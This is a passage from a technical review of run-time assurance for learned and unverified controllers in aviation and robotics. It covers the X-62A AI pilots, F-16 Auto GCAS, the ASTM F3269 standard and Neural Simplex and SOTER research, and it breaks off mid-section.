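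Langley went on to address several hazards at once with a highly assured system that monitors an ordinary commercial autopilot (Ancel et al., 2024). It covers four hazards: losing navigation, losing the radio link, getting too close to an obstacle and losing control of the aircraft. One function assesses the risk from each hazard. Another tracks which flight modes the autopilot still has available, ranks the possible responses, and either carries one out or leaves it to the pilot. Langley's software thus chooses among available responses, whereas EVAA's Moral Compass chooses which monitor gets control. Considering only available responses rules out manoeuvres that a damaged aircraft can no longer perform, although the software still has to prioritise the risks.

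Ancel et al. (2022) had earlier tested the design in simulation and on small drones, and checked its software against NASA's assurance standards. It remains hard to measure how much safety such systems add. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) proposed a new measure, "assurance efficacy", in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, because existing methods did not assess this added safety properly.

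### Learned pilots in the X-62A

In the most demanding flights, a learned controller flew a fighter. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, began in 2019 and used dogfighting to study how far pilots could trust artificial intelligence. In August 2020, the winning agent in a simulated competition defeated an experienced F-16 pilot (DARPA, 2023).

The agents then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had used for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. The agents made 12 flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Four organisations supplied agents for ACE, including Shield AI, whose *Autonomy for the World* describes extensive training by reinforcement learning. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, which DARPA's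 *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air.

The agent had two safeguards, one human and one automatic, and the official evidence is clearest for the human one. Edwards Air Force Base states that safety pilots were on board and could disengage the agent independently, but did not have to during the dogfights. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes an automatic system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range of operation. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. On a research aircraft like this, a trip normally disconnects the experimental controller and returns control to the safety pilot.

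This is close to the Simplex arrangement. ACE's manager, quoted by SpaceWar, said the X-62A let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft and save at least a year, a benefit that Sha and colleagues had hoped Simplex would bring.

The fallback was a safety pilot, and nobody has published a recoverable region for the aircraft and pilot together. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports manoeuvres at more than 550 miles an hour. At that speed the aircraft covers about 800 feet in a second, so a pilot who took one second to react would need at least that much room. An officer told The Debrief that the school began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones, and only then had aircraft meet nose to nose.

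The public accounts do not list the 200 limits, explain whether any of them predict the aircraft's future state, or report how often one tripped while an agent was flying. Without the trip counts, it is unclear why the pilots never needed their switch in the dogfights. The agents may have flown safely, or the automatic trips may have stopped them first.

*Have Leash*, a hypothetical flight test, would use a more explicit form of run-time assurance. A neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another while a separate system prevented collisions and kept the aircraft within a geofence. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses the test's hazards and derives safety constraints for it. Engineers have since used the X-62A to evaluate safety rules for autonomous agents in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS. When Lockheed Martin used the aircraft to test software that evades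 missiles, test pilots could still disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

### The VENOM F-16s

Only one X-62A exists. Under the VENOM programme, the Air Force and DARPA are converting several ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and that an agent took control about a month later. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent.

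DARPA (2026) announced the flights on 16 July and described a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. It did not mention automatic safety trips, limits on the agent's commands or a computer that could take over by itself, or report whether a pilot has had to intervene. DARPA says engineers added the equipment without changing the jet's core software, so the F-16's ordinary flight computer may still restrict what the agent can make the aircraft do. Any such protection was designed around a human pilot's commands, and DARPA has not explained how the engineers checked that it is enough for an agent's.

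## What has automatic ground collision avoidance shown in service?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014, so it is the main evidence of how a trusted fallback performs in everyday service. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified advanced controller. Pilots can black out in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or focus so hard on a target that they stop watching their altitude. This can cause *controlled flight into terrain*, a crash in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

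### Why warnings were not enough

The F-16 already had several systems that warned the pilot about the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why those warnings did not work well. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot has the dive under control. A fighter diving at 42 degrees and 800 miles an hour loses about 785 feet of height every second, so a warning that allows two seconds for a reaction must sound almost 1,600 feet higher than an automatic recovery would have to start. Pilots who fly low on purpose hear many unnecessary warnings and learn to ignore them. An F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up.

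Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent these crashes, and Griffin and colleagues report that a pilot's flying experience made no difference to the crash rate. The Air Force concluded that it needed a system that could act without the pilot.

### Predict, compare, recover

Auto GCAS on the F-16 always uses the same recovery. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. During flight it repeats four steps:

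1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
2. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map and scans the terrain ahead. The scanned area is usually shaped like a fan. It bends into a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which reduces the map to a two-dimensional profile.
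4. It lays the predicted path over the profile and starts the recovery if the two touch.

According to Air Force Reserve Command, the pull continues until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, and the pilot then resumes flying. The system uses the same simulated recovery check as some Simplex switches, with one fixed manoeuvre as the baseline controller. Keeping the highest point in each strip is a cautious simplification, since the system treats a peak off to one side as if it were straight ahead. This may make it start a recovery too early, but not too late.

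The height an aircraft needs depends heavily on its speed. If it pulls *n* g out of a dive at angle γ while its speed *v* stays constant, it loses

(*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 5-g pull from a 42-degree dive at 800 miles an hour, this is about 2,660 feet. At half the speed it is only about 670 feet. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a real dive at about that angle and the higher speed. In March 2021, the system took over an F-22 at 4,520 feet above the Pacific, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water, a loss of 2,790 feet.

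The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which enforces a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. The F-16 and F-35 versions keep recalculating the height at which the recovery must start, so a pilot can fly low as long as the aircraft could still climb away.

Only the part that commands the recovery has to meet the standards for flight-critical software and run on redundant computers. Ordinary avionics can handle the map and the predictions because monitors in the flight control system check the other parts and block the recovery if one of them is faulty.

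### From the AFTI/F-16 to the fleet

Auto GCAS was first built to protect pilots from an automatic controller. In the mid-1980s, engineers used the AFTI/F-16, the aircraft with the simple analogue backup, to test an Automated Maneuvering Attack System that linked the sensors directly to the flight controls. General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986) gives the goal as releasing weapons during a 4- to 5-g manoeuvre as low as 200 feet above the ground. If the automation made a mistake at that height, the pilot would have almost no time to react.

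The first version of Auto GCAS measured height with a radar pointed straight down, so it could not detect a hill ahead. Engineers replaced the radar with a digital terrain map in 1992. An American and Swedish programme demonstrated the system on a standard F-16 in 1998, but the aircraft needed new hardware that cost too much. By 2005, the Air Force had upgraded its newer F-16s enough to run Auto GCAS without new hardware. A new test programme ran from 2007 to 2010, installation began in 2013, and the system entered service in autumn 2014. The 16-year delay after the demonstration was largely due to the cost of the hardware that supported the fallback.

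### Do no harm

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their missions.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the other requirements, the system becomes inactive. Collision prevention ranks last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots hardly ever fly into the ground and nearly all the flights the system monitors need no help. On those flights, an unwanted 5-g pull beside another aircraft could kill people who were in no danger.

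An unwanted recovery in empty sky would do less harm, but it could ruin a bombing run. Pilots can override the system, and those who had learned to ignore false warnings would have good reason to override false recoveries too. Pilots who turn the system off lose its protection, so avoiding unwanted recoveries also helps prevent crashes. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision. The system mostly achieves this by waiting until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

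In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, Tucker Hamilton, who directed the F-35 test force, says that checking for nuisance activations is part of the testers' job. He also warns pilots not to use the system "as a crutch" and advises them to fly as if it were not there.

These priorities are the reverse of those in a Simplex switch, which defaults to the baseline controller when safety is uncertain. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control unless there is good evidence of a coming collision. This is why its map and predictions can run on less reliable computers. If those computers fail, the aircraft is no worse off than one without the system.

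### Pilots and aircraft saved

The best-known recovery took place in May 2016. A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the recovery and pulled harder. The aircraft fell from 17,000 to 4,000 feet (SOFREP, *17,000 to 4,000 in a matter of seconds*). *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that this was the fourth confirmed save.

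A warning would not have helped this pilot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that blackouts of this kind last 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery. A fighter losing 785 feet a second would fall more than 9,000 feet in the first 12 seconds.

Automatic ground collision avoidance had saved eight pilots by 2019, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft command. The latest count, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave in December 2026, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s in 2022, so either the system has saved no more F-16s since then or the published total is out of date.

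The F-35's version is based on the F-16's. Lockheed Martin and the F-35 programme office finished flight tests in 2018 and planned to start fitting it in 2019, seven years earlier than expected, according to Janes. The programme office estimates that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. The Air Force's 2022 count included three F-22s but no F-35s.

### Aircraft without protection

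On 4 April 2018, an F-16 pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, blacked out during practice and died. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot reached 8.56 g in a descending half-loop and stopped moving the controls about 3,500 feet above the ground. At that dive angle, an F-16 needed at least 2,300 feet to recover, and the aircraft passed that height about two seconds later. The pilot began to pull back on the stick at about 400 feet, one second before impact.

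An automatic recovery might have worked if it had started in those two seconds, but the Thunderbirds' aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, according to an Air Force statement discussed in the pilots' forum thread *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash* (Hopefulflyer389, raimius and precontact, 2018). The thread also includes a practical objection to using the system in a display team, whose aircraft fly very low and very close together. If it suddenly rolled one aircraft level and pulled it up, it could cause a collision.

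Many other aircraft went without the system because of their age or who owned them. Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 older F-16s worldwide whose analogue flight computers could not run it, and proposed adding digital processors in the computers' spare slots. When Popular Science published its article, about a third of the Air Force's F-16s still lacked the system. Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced only in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get it. The US Navy has acknowledged that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that installation on the Navy's newer F/A-18s was about to begin.

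Auto GCAS cannot protect an aircraft if it cannot determine the aircraft's position. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a December 2023 accident in South Korea in which the combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The pilot lost the main flight instruments and became disoriented. Auto GCAS depends on the same kind of navigation data to locate an aircraft on its map, so one failure can both disorient the pilot and disable the fallback.

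### How strong is the evidence?

No one can observe what would have happened without the system, so classifying an incident as a save requires judgement. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder for the F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin, following a separate review within the Department of Defense, counts one. In one of the disputed incidents, the system did no more than sound an alert at 1,540 feet above the sea, and the pilot levelled off at 1,430 feet. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot had not known how low the aircraft was.

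Counting saves also cannot reveal the overconfidence Hamilton warned about. If pilots take more risks because they trust the system, it will save some of them from dives they would otherwise have avoided. Comparing crash rates for F-16s with and without Auto GCAS would give better evidence, although the aircraft without it are mostly older and may fly different missions. Save totals also leave out unnecessary recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent.

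Tests provide some of the missing evidence. Griffin and colleagues report that Auto GCAS could have prevented every past F-16 crash of this kind in which the landing gear was up, which excludes most take-off and landing accidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a figure of 98% for fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. Past crashes are a sensible test, but they may not include every situation pilots will meet. After the system entered service, the test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

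The saves are still good evidence that a simple automatic fallback can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable controller. But the problem suits a fallback unusually well, because there is one hazard, the same short manoeuvre nearly always avoids it, and the terrain stays where the map shows it. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force also developed a system to prevent collisions between aircraft, where the hazard moves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* described the combined air and ground system as near transition to service when the ground system had already saved 11 pilots.

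### If a neural network were flying

A neural network flying an F-16 near the ground would keep these advantages, because Auto GCAS predicts its own recovery from the aircraft's present state and needs no model of the pilot. A learned controller with a different job might have none of them. A car in traffic, for example, is surrounded by moving hazards, and braking hard can cause a collision.

A network might also need rescuing much more often than a pilot does. Griffin and colleagues assume 300 flight hours a year per aircraft in their cost estimates. If 600 F-16s flew that much for 12 years, 12 saves would amount to one every 180,000 hours. If the recovery failed once in a thousand attempts, the Air Force would lose an aircraft that way every 180 million hours with pilots flying, but every thousand hours with a network that dived at the ground once an hour.

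Engineers would also have to reconsider the order of the requirements, because Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge when it detects a fault in itself. That is usually safe with a trained pilot, but engineers could not assume it would be safe with an unverified network. The recovery also lasts only seconds and depends on the pilot to fly the aircraft afterwards, as the student did in 2016. A faulty network might dive again, so the aircraft would need another fallback that could fly it home, as the safety pilots in the X-62A could.

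## What does the aviation standard for run-time assurance require?

The maker of a civil aircraft flown by a neural network would have to convince an aviation authority that the network's fallback was good enough. ASTM F3269 is a standard for making that case. ASTM International, a standards organisation, first issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), can also apply to piloted aircraft and ground systems. One of its examples is a ground collision avoidance system like the F-16's, in which the pilot is the unverified part.

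### The certification bargain

Authorities normally approve aircraft software on evidence about how its developers built it. A safety assessment first determines how serious a function's failure would be, which sets the function's design assurance level. If a failure would be catastrophic, the function needs Level A. The developers then have to write detailed requirements, trace the code to them, test it against them and show that it does nothing unintended.

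A trained network doesn't fit this process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning, explains that training produces the low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to what the function is supposed to do. Ordinary commercial parts can have a similar problem if the supplier won't release the source code.

F3269 requires assurance for the parts that guard the advanced controller, but not for the controller itself. The standard's term for this controller is the *complex function*, which can be any hardware or software that has not been through accepted aviation assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the rule that they and others on the working group adopted. The applicant determines which assurance level the complex function would have needed, and every part that guards it must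 meet that level. If the function would have needed Level A, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet Level A.

Developers can then improve the complex function after certification with little new approval work, much as Sha and his colleagues wanted factories to be able to. This saves effort only if the guards are much easier to certify than the function. ASTM also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

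### Four trusted parts

The reference architecture divides the Simplex decision module into a monitor and a switch, and adds a component that checks incoming data.

| Part | Simplex counterpart | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Advanced controller | No assurance level, though designers should still test that it works as intended |
| Input manager | None | Check incoming data, and report its accuracy and delay |
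| Safety monitor | Decision module | Detect behaviour that will lead out of the safe state, and select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Decision module | Obey only the monitor, and pass on exactly one source of commands |
| Recovery function | Baseline controller | Use only assured data, have an output ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its limits |

The input manager protects against faulty sensors, which the early Simplex pendulum could not have handled. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. It also checks independent measurements against a known model of how they should behave together. If the satellite position jumps by a mile in one second while the airspeed stays at 100 knots, at least one of the readings is wrong. When the monitor watches the complex function's output, that output must also pass through the input manager,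 so that malformed data from a faulty network is less likely to corrupt the monitor.

A person can fill some of these roles. An FAA software specialist contributed an example in which an autopilot keeps learning during flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an automatic recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

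A system may have several monitors and recovery functions, in which case an *arbitrator* must choose between conflicting recommendations according to a stated priority, such as the lowest-risk outcome. NASA's EVAA architecture influenced these requirements. They give the switch one clear instruction but do not solve EVAA's problem of conflicting hazards. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration among the problems that need more research.

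### Limits, delays and coverage

The designer must set two limits. The outer limit, the *predefined bounds*, marks the edge of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means the run-time assurance system has failed. At the inner limit, the *trigger threshold*, the monitor activates a recovery function. The aircraft counts as safe whether it returns inside the threshold, after which the complex function can resume control, or stays between the two limits with the recovery function in control.

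The distance between the limits depends on timing. Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. Reading and checking the sensors takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor and switch take another 0.1, and the recovery function needs 0.3 seconds to begin a turn. The drone covers 10 metres in that time. If the turn itself carries it 60 metres closer to the edge, the threshold must be at least 70 metres inside the edge, plus a margin for wind and position errors. F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

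They must also determine the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which its protection works. Let *D*<sub>R</sub> be all the operating points at which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and *D*<sub>M</sub> all the points at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

*D*<sub>RTA</sub> = *D*<sub>R</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>M</sub>

Designers need design-time evidence for both sets. If part of the intended operation falls outside the coverage, they must either develop another monitor or recovery function for that part or prohibit the aircraft from operating there.

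Prohibiting a gap is not always practical, because the recovery functions may cover separate ranges of conditions. Suppose a drone that takes off vertically has one recovery function that works below 5 metres per second and another that works above 15. The drone must pass through the speeds in between to get from hovering to cruising. If those speeds are prohibited, it can never use the second function, so it needs a third to cover them.

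The formula also leaves out whether the monitor and the recovery function suit each other. A point could belong to both sets because a monitor detects one kind of misbehaviour there and a recovery function works there, even though another kind goes undetected. In their account of the process, Nagarajan and colleagues require more strictly that the monitor can trigger a *suitable* recovery function. Designers facing several hazards would do well to check coverage separately for each one.

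*D*<sub>R</sub> is essentially the recoverable region. F3269 requires designers to compute it but doesn't prescribe how, so they could use ellipsoids, reachability analysis or another method. The working group deliberately left out such details to allow for many kinds of system. The authority therefore has to judge whether the chosen method is strong enough, which is the hardest part of the safety argument.

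### What changed in 2021

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), had nine pages, and the second, from 2021, has 21. The 2021 edition allows the monitor to check the complex function directly as well as the state of the aircraft, which was all the 2017 monitor checked. The protected system can now be an engine or a single avionics function instead of a whole aircraft, and designers can guard several functions separately if their outputs don't conflict. The second edition also adds the coverage calculation and the arbitrator.

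The revision dropped useful advice that the fallback's commands should be as simple as practicable, and that the complex function may not be working properly if the fallback acts repeatedly during a single mission.

### A learned guidance function at Level A

Suppose a company is developing a pilotless air taxi. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the heading and rate of climb as the aircraft crosses hilly country. A wrong choice could send the aircraft into a hillside, so the safety assessment assigns the guidance function Level A. The company adds a terrain monitor and a recovery function that makes the aircraft climb.

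Under F3269, the company does not have to trace the network's behaviour to requirements or prove anything about its training. It still owes the following evidence:

1. **Development:** The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function each meet Level A, including any existing autopilot that carries out the climb.
2. **Data:** The terrain map and the measured position are good enough for the monitor and the recovery function to use. An ordinary satellite receiver might be acceptable, but only if the input manager's checks can be shown to catch its errors.
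3. **Coverage:** The monitor detects the danger and the climb clears the terrain at every speed, weight and height at which the network may fly.
4. **Timing:** The climb starts early enough even with the longest delays.
5. **Switching:** The change of control does no harm, for example if the network has just put the aircraft into a steep turn.
6. **Failures of the guards:** The system detects and handles faults in its own trusted parts.

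F3269 leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes, so the company must also show that the network cannot take processor time or memory that the monitor needs. All of this evidence concerns terrain. If the network could also steer into another aircraft, the company would need a monitor and a recovery function for that hazard, and would have to argue that the two recoveries work together.

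A design assurance level is not a failure rate, so even complete Level A evidence would not show how often the passengers would be in danger. As with a network protected by Auto GCAS, that also depends on how often the network needs rescuing. To meet a target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, no more than one rescue in ten million may fail if the network needs rescuing once every 100 hours, or one in 100,000 if it needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours.

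The network's quality therefore affects safety even though the network has no assurance level. An upgrade could make the fallback act 100 times as often without changing any of the Level A parts. A company that wants to upgrade the network freely would need to keep measuring how often the fallback acts, and stop using any version that exceeds the rate assumed in the safety assessment.

### When the fallback acts often

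Frequent use of the fallback also reduces *availability*, the share of time that the aircraft can do its job. A drone whose recovery function keeps it circling for the whole flight stays within its bounds but delivers nothing. Circling can also become dangerous, because the fuel or battery eventually runs out. The safety assessment for the air taxi would have to consider long periods when the network is unavailable as well as bad commands from it.

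Switching to the fallback is most disruptive when it ends the flight. The 2017 edition distinguished temporary recovery functions, which return control, from terminal ones, which keep it until the flight ends. If a delivery company flies 1,000 drones for two hours a day, and each drone opens its parachute once every 1,000 flight hours, an average of two drones a day will come down by parachute. A parachute might be an acceptable fallback for a network that almost never fails, but hardly for one that fails every week.

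A terminal fallback is more practical where few people are at risk. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones that fly low over unpopulated areas. If a drone crosses its geofence, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. The risk assessment rates this operation as lower risk than ordinary certified aircraft. Here run-time assurance enforces the conditions that keep the risk low, so it can reduce the amount of evidence required.

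False alarms reduce availability without making anyone safer. ASTM recommends that designers state an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching between the two controllers. It doesn't limit how often the fallback may be used when it is needed.

### The position of regulators

F3269 is a voluntary practice, and following it does not get an aircraft approved. According to the 2017 text, which ASTM reprints in its comparison of the editions, F3269 was expected to become an "acceptable, but not the only, means of compliance". The text also stresses that the applicant and the authority should agree on which standards to use. The 2021 edition notes that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

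SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in America and Europe, are instead drafting a process for developing the learned component itself, including its requirements, data and training. Their joint draft is known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. The first issue will apply only up to Level C, and only to networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. This excludes the air taxi's network, which learned by reinforcement, and the FAA specialist's autopilot, which learns in flight.

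In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the document by June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. The web page for the European working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been similarly cautious. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA said that it would initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no Level A or B items. It also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component. This leaves some doubt about whether EASA would accept the F3269 approach, in which guards outside the component allow it to have no assurance level. The paper's objectives include monitoring a network's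 inputs and outputs in operation, but in addition to evidence about its data, training and ability to handle new cases, whereas F3269 allows monitoring to replace that evidence.

EASA is still preparing its rules. It published a first proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the third issue adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during operation. Comments on the November proposal closed in March, and as of September, EASA had not responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

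It is unclear whether the FAA would approve a learned function at Level A based on its guards. FAA staff helped write F3269, and SAE and EUROCAE presented their draft at an FAA meeting on machine learning in August 2025, but neither fact means the FAA has accepted either document.

It is also unclear whether any certified product relies on F3269. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, but the listing names no authority that has accepted the standard and no product that uses it. The F-16's Auto GCAS does not settle the question, because it is a military system that entered service three years before the first edition appeared.

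## How was Simplex changed for neural networks and black-box controllers?

Sha and his colleagues designed Simplex for software upgrades. According to Phan and colleagues, a controller that gave an unrecoverable command in the original design stayed disabled until someone turned it back on by hand. That suits a program with a bug, because a programmer has to fix it anyway. With a neural network, the baseline controller may have to take over many times on one trip, and the network can learn from each takeover. Researchers have therefore relaxed the original assumptions, starting with the rule that the baseline controller keeps control once it takes over. Some even leave the baseline controller unverified.

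### Retraining the network after a rescue

The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the baseline controller is running and returns control to the network automatically. The switch to the baseline controller follows the usual Simplex rule, and a reverse switching condition determines when the network regains control. This condition must be false in any state where the network's next command would trigger a switch to the baseline controller. Otherwise, the system could execute an unsafe command when the network regains control.

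Phan and colleagues suggest two reverse conditions for returning control to the network. The first is met if, in a simulation of the network and the plant over several steps, no step would trigger the forward switch. The second is met once the plant is far enough from the switching boundary.

Their simulated rover uses the second. It travels at up to 0.8 metres per second, needs 20 centimetres to stop at that speed, and must stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle. The designers add 1 centimetre for parts of an obstacle that may lie between the sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

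While the baseline controller drives, the network runs in *shadow mode*, which means that it keeps producing commands but they do not reach the plant. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It takes the command the network would have given and adds some random noise, so that the examples vary more.
2. It simulates that command for one step.
3. It gives the command a large penalty if it would have triggered a switch, and otherwise the ordinary reward for good performance.
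4. It adds the result to a pool of examples and updates the network.

The rover's network lost 20,000 points for a command that would have triggered a switch and gained 10,000 for reaching its target. Every other command received a small penalty that depended on the remaining distance to the target. The pool started with a million examples from the network's original training, which made the retraining more stable.

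After initially training the network for 5 million steps, the researchers ran the protected rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The baseline controller took over in 456 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with the network receiving one update for each of those steps. The researchers then tested the original and retrained networks without protection, each from the same 1,000 starting positions.

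| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a command that would trigger a switch | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Another 3 million steps of the original training helped much less. Retraining is more efficient because it concentrates on the situations the network handles badly. However, the 12 obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and the switch is still necessary because the network had to be rescued in eight runs out of 1,000.

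The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that measures the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes and pumps insulin automatically. Too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low, and the pump cannot remove insulin, so the baseline controller can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if blood sugar would stay above 4 millimoles per litre after the pump is turned off. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar, since turning off the pump does not help a patient whose blood sugar is too high.

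Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this network. The baseline controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In tests without protection, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network in none. The paper attributes the improvement to 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, since each takeover should have produced at least one update.

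Retraining cannot weaken the safety guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the network. It makes the fallback take over less often, which improves availability in a system whose fallback can only brake or switch off a pump.

### Returning control without a model of the network

Simulating the network is useful only if it behaves the same way after it regains control. SOTER (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, avoids relying on this assumption. A programmer supplies the two controllers and two sets of states, and the compiler generates the decision module.

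The larger set, called *safe*, corresponds to the recoverable region. The smaller set, called *safer*, lies well within it. If the decision module runs every Δ seconds, the advanced controller may keep control only while

Reach(*s*, ∗, 2Δ) ⊆ *safe*

where *s* is the robot's present state and the asterisk stands for every possible command. Control returns when the robot enters *safer*, from which no sequence of commands can take it out of *safe* within 2Δ.

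The decision module looks two periods ahead because the baseline controller runs on its own schedule and may not act until almost a full period after the switch. In Desai and colleagues' drone example, the module runs every 150 milliseconds, so it looks 300 milliseconds ahead.

Assuming the worst command for that long makes the switch take over earlier. The car in the earlier example can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared and checks its state every half second. At 3 metres per second, a switch that allows for one period of the worst command must take over when an emergency stop would leave less than 3.25 metres to spare. Allowing for two periods raises this to 7 metres. But the only thing engineers need to know about the advanced controller is which commands it can output.

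The baseline controller must also bring the robot into *safer* eventually. The safety proof doesn't need this condition, but without it the robot might never switch back to its better controller.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone. With its off-the-shelf flight controller, the drone overshot turns at high speed and hit obstacles. They report that SOTER kept the drone safe in simulation and in real flights, even when they deliberately added bugs. However, they simplified the problem considerably by using stationary obstacles on a known map, assuming no wind, and trusting the estimates of the drone's position. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) presents a version for the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software.

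### Returning control after a fixed time

A simpler rule is to wait. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement two metres wide. They trained the advanced controller by reinforcement learning on simulated recordings of three conventional controllers. The fallback uses *pure pursuit*, steering towards a point one metre ahead on the path, and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

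To find the recoverable region, the researchers simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From states inside the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path and always settled back onto it within 12.45 seconds. The switch therefore keeps the fallback running for at least 12.45 seconds each time, to prevent the instability that repeated switching can cause.

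The researchers simulated each controller 30 times on a track with square corners. They also tested a learned controller whose training they had cut short.

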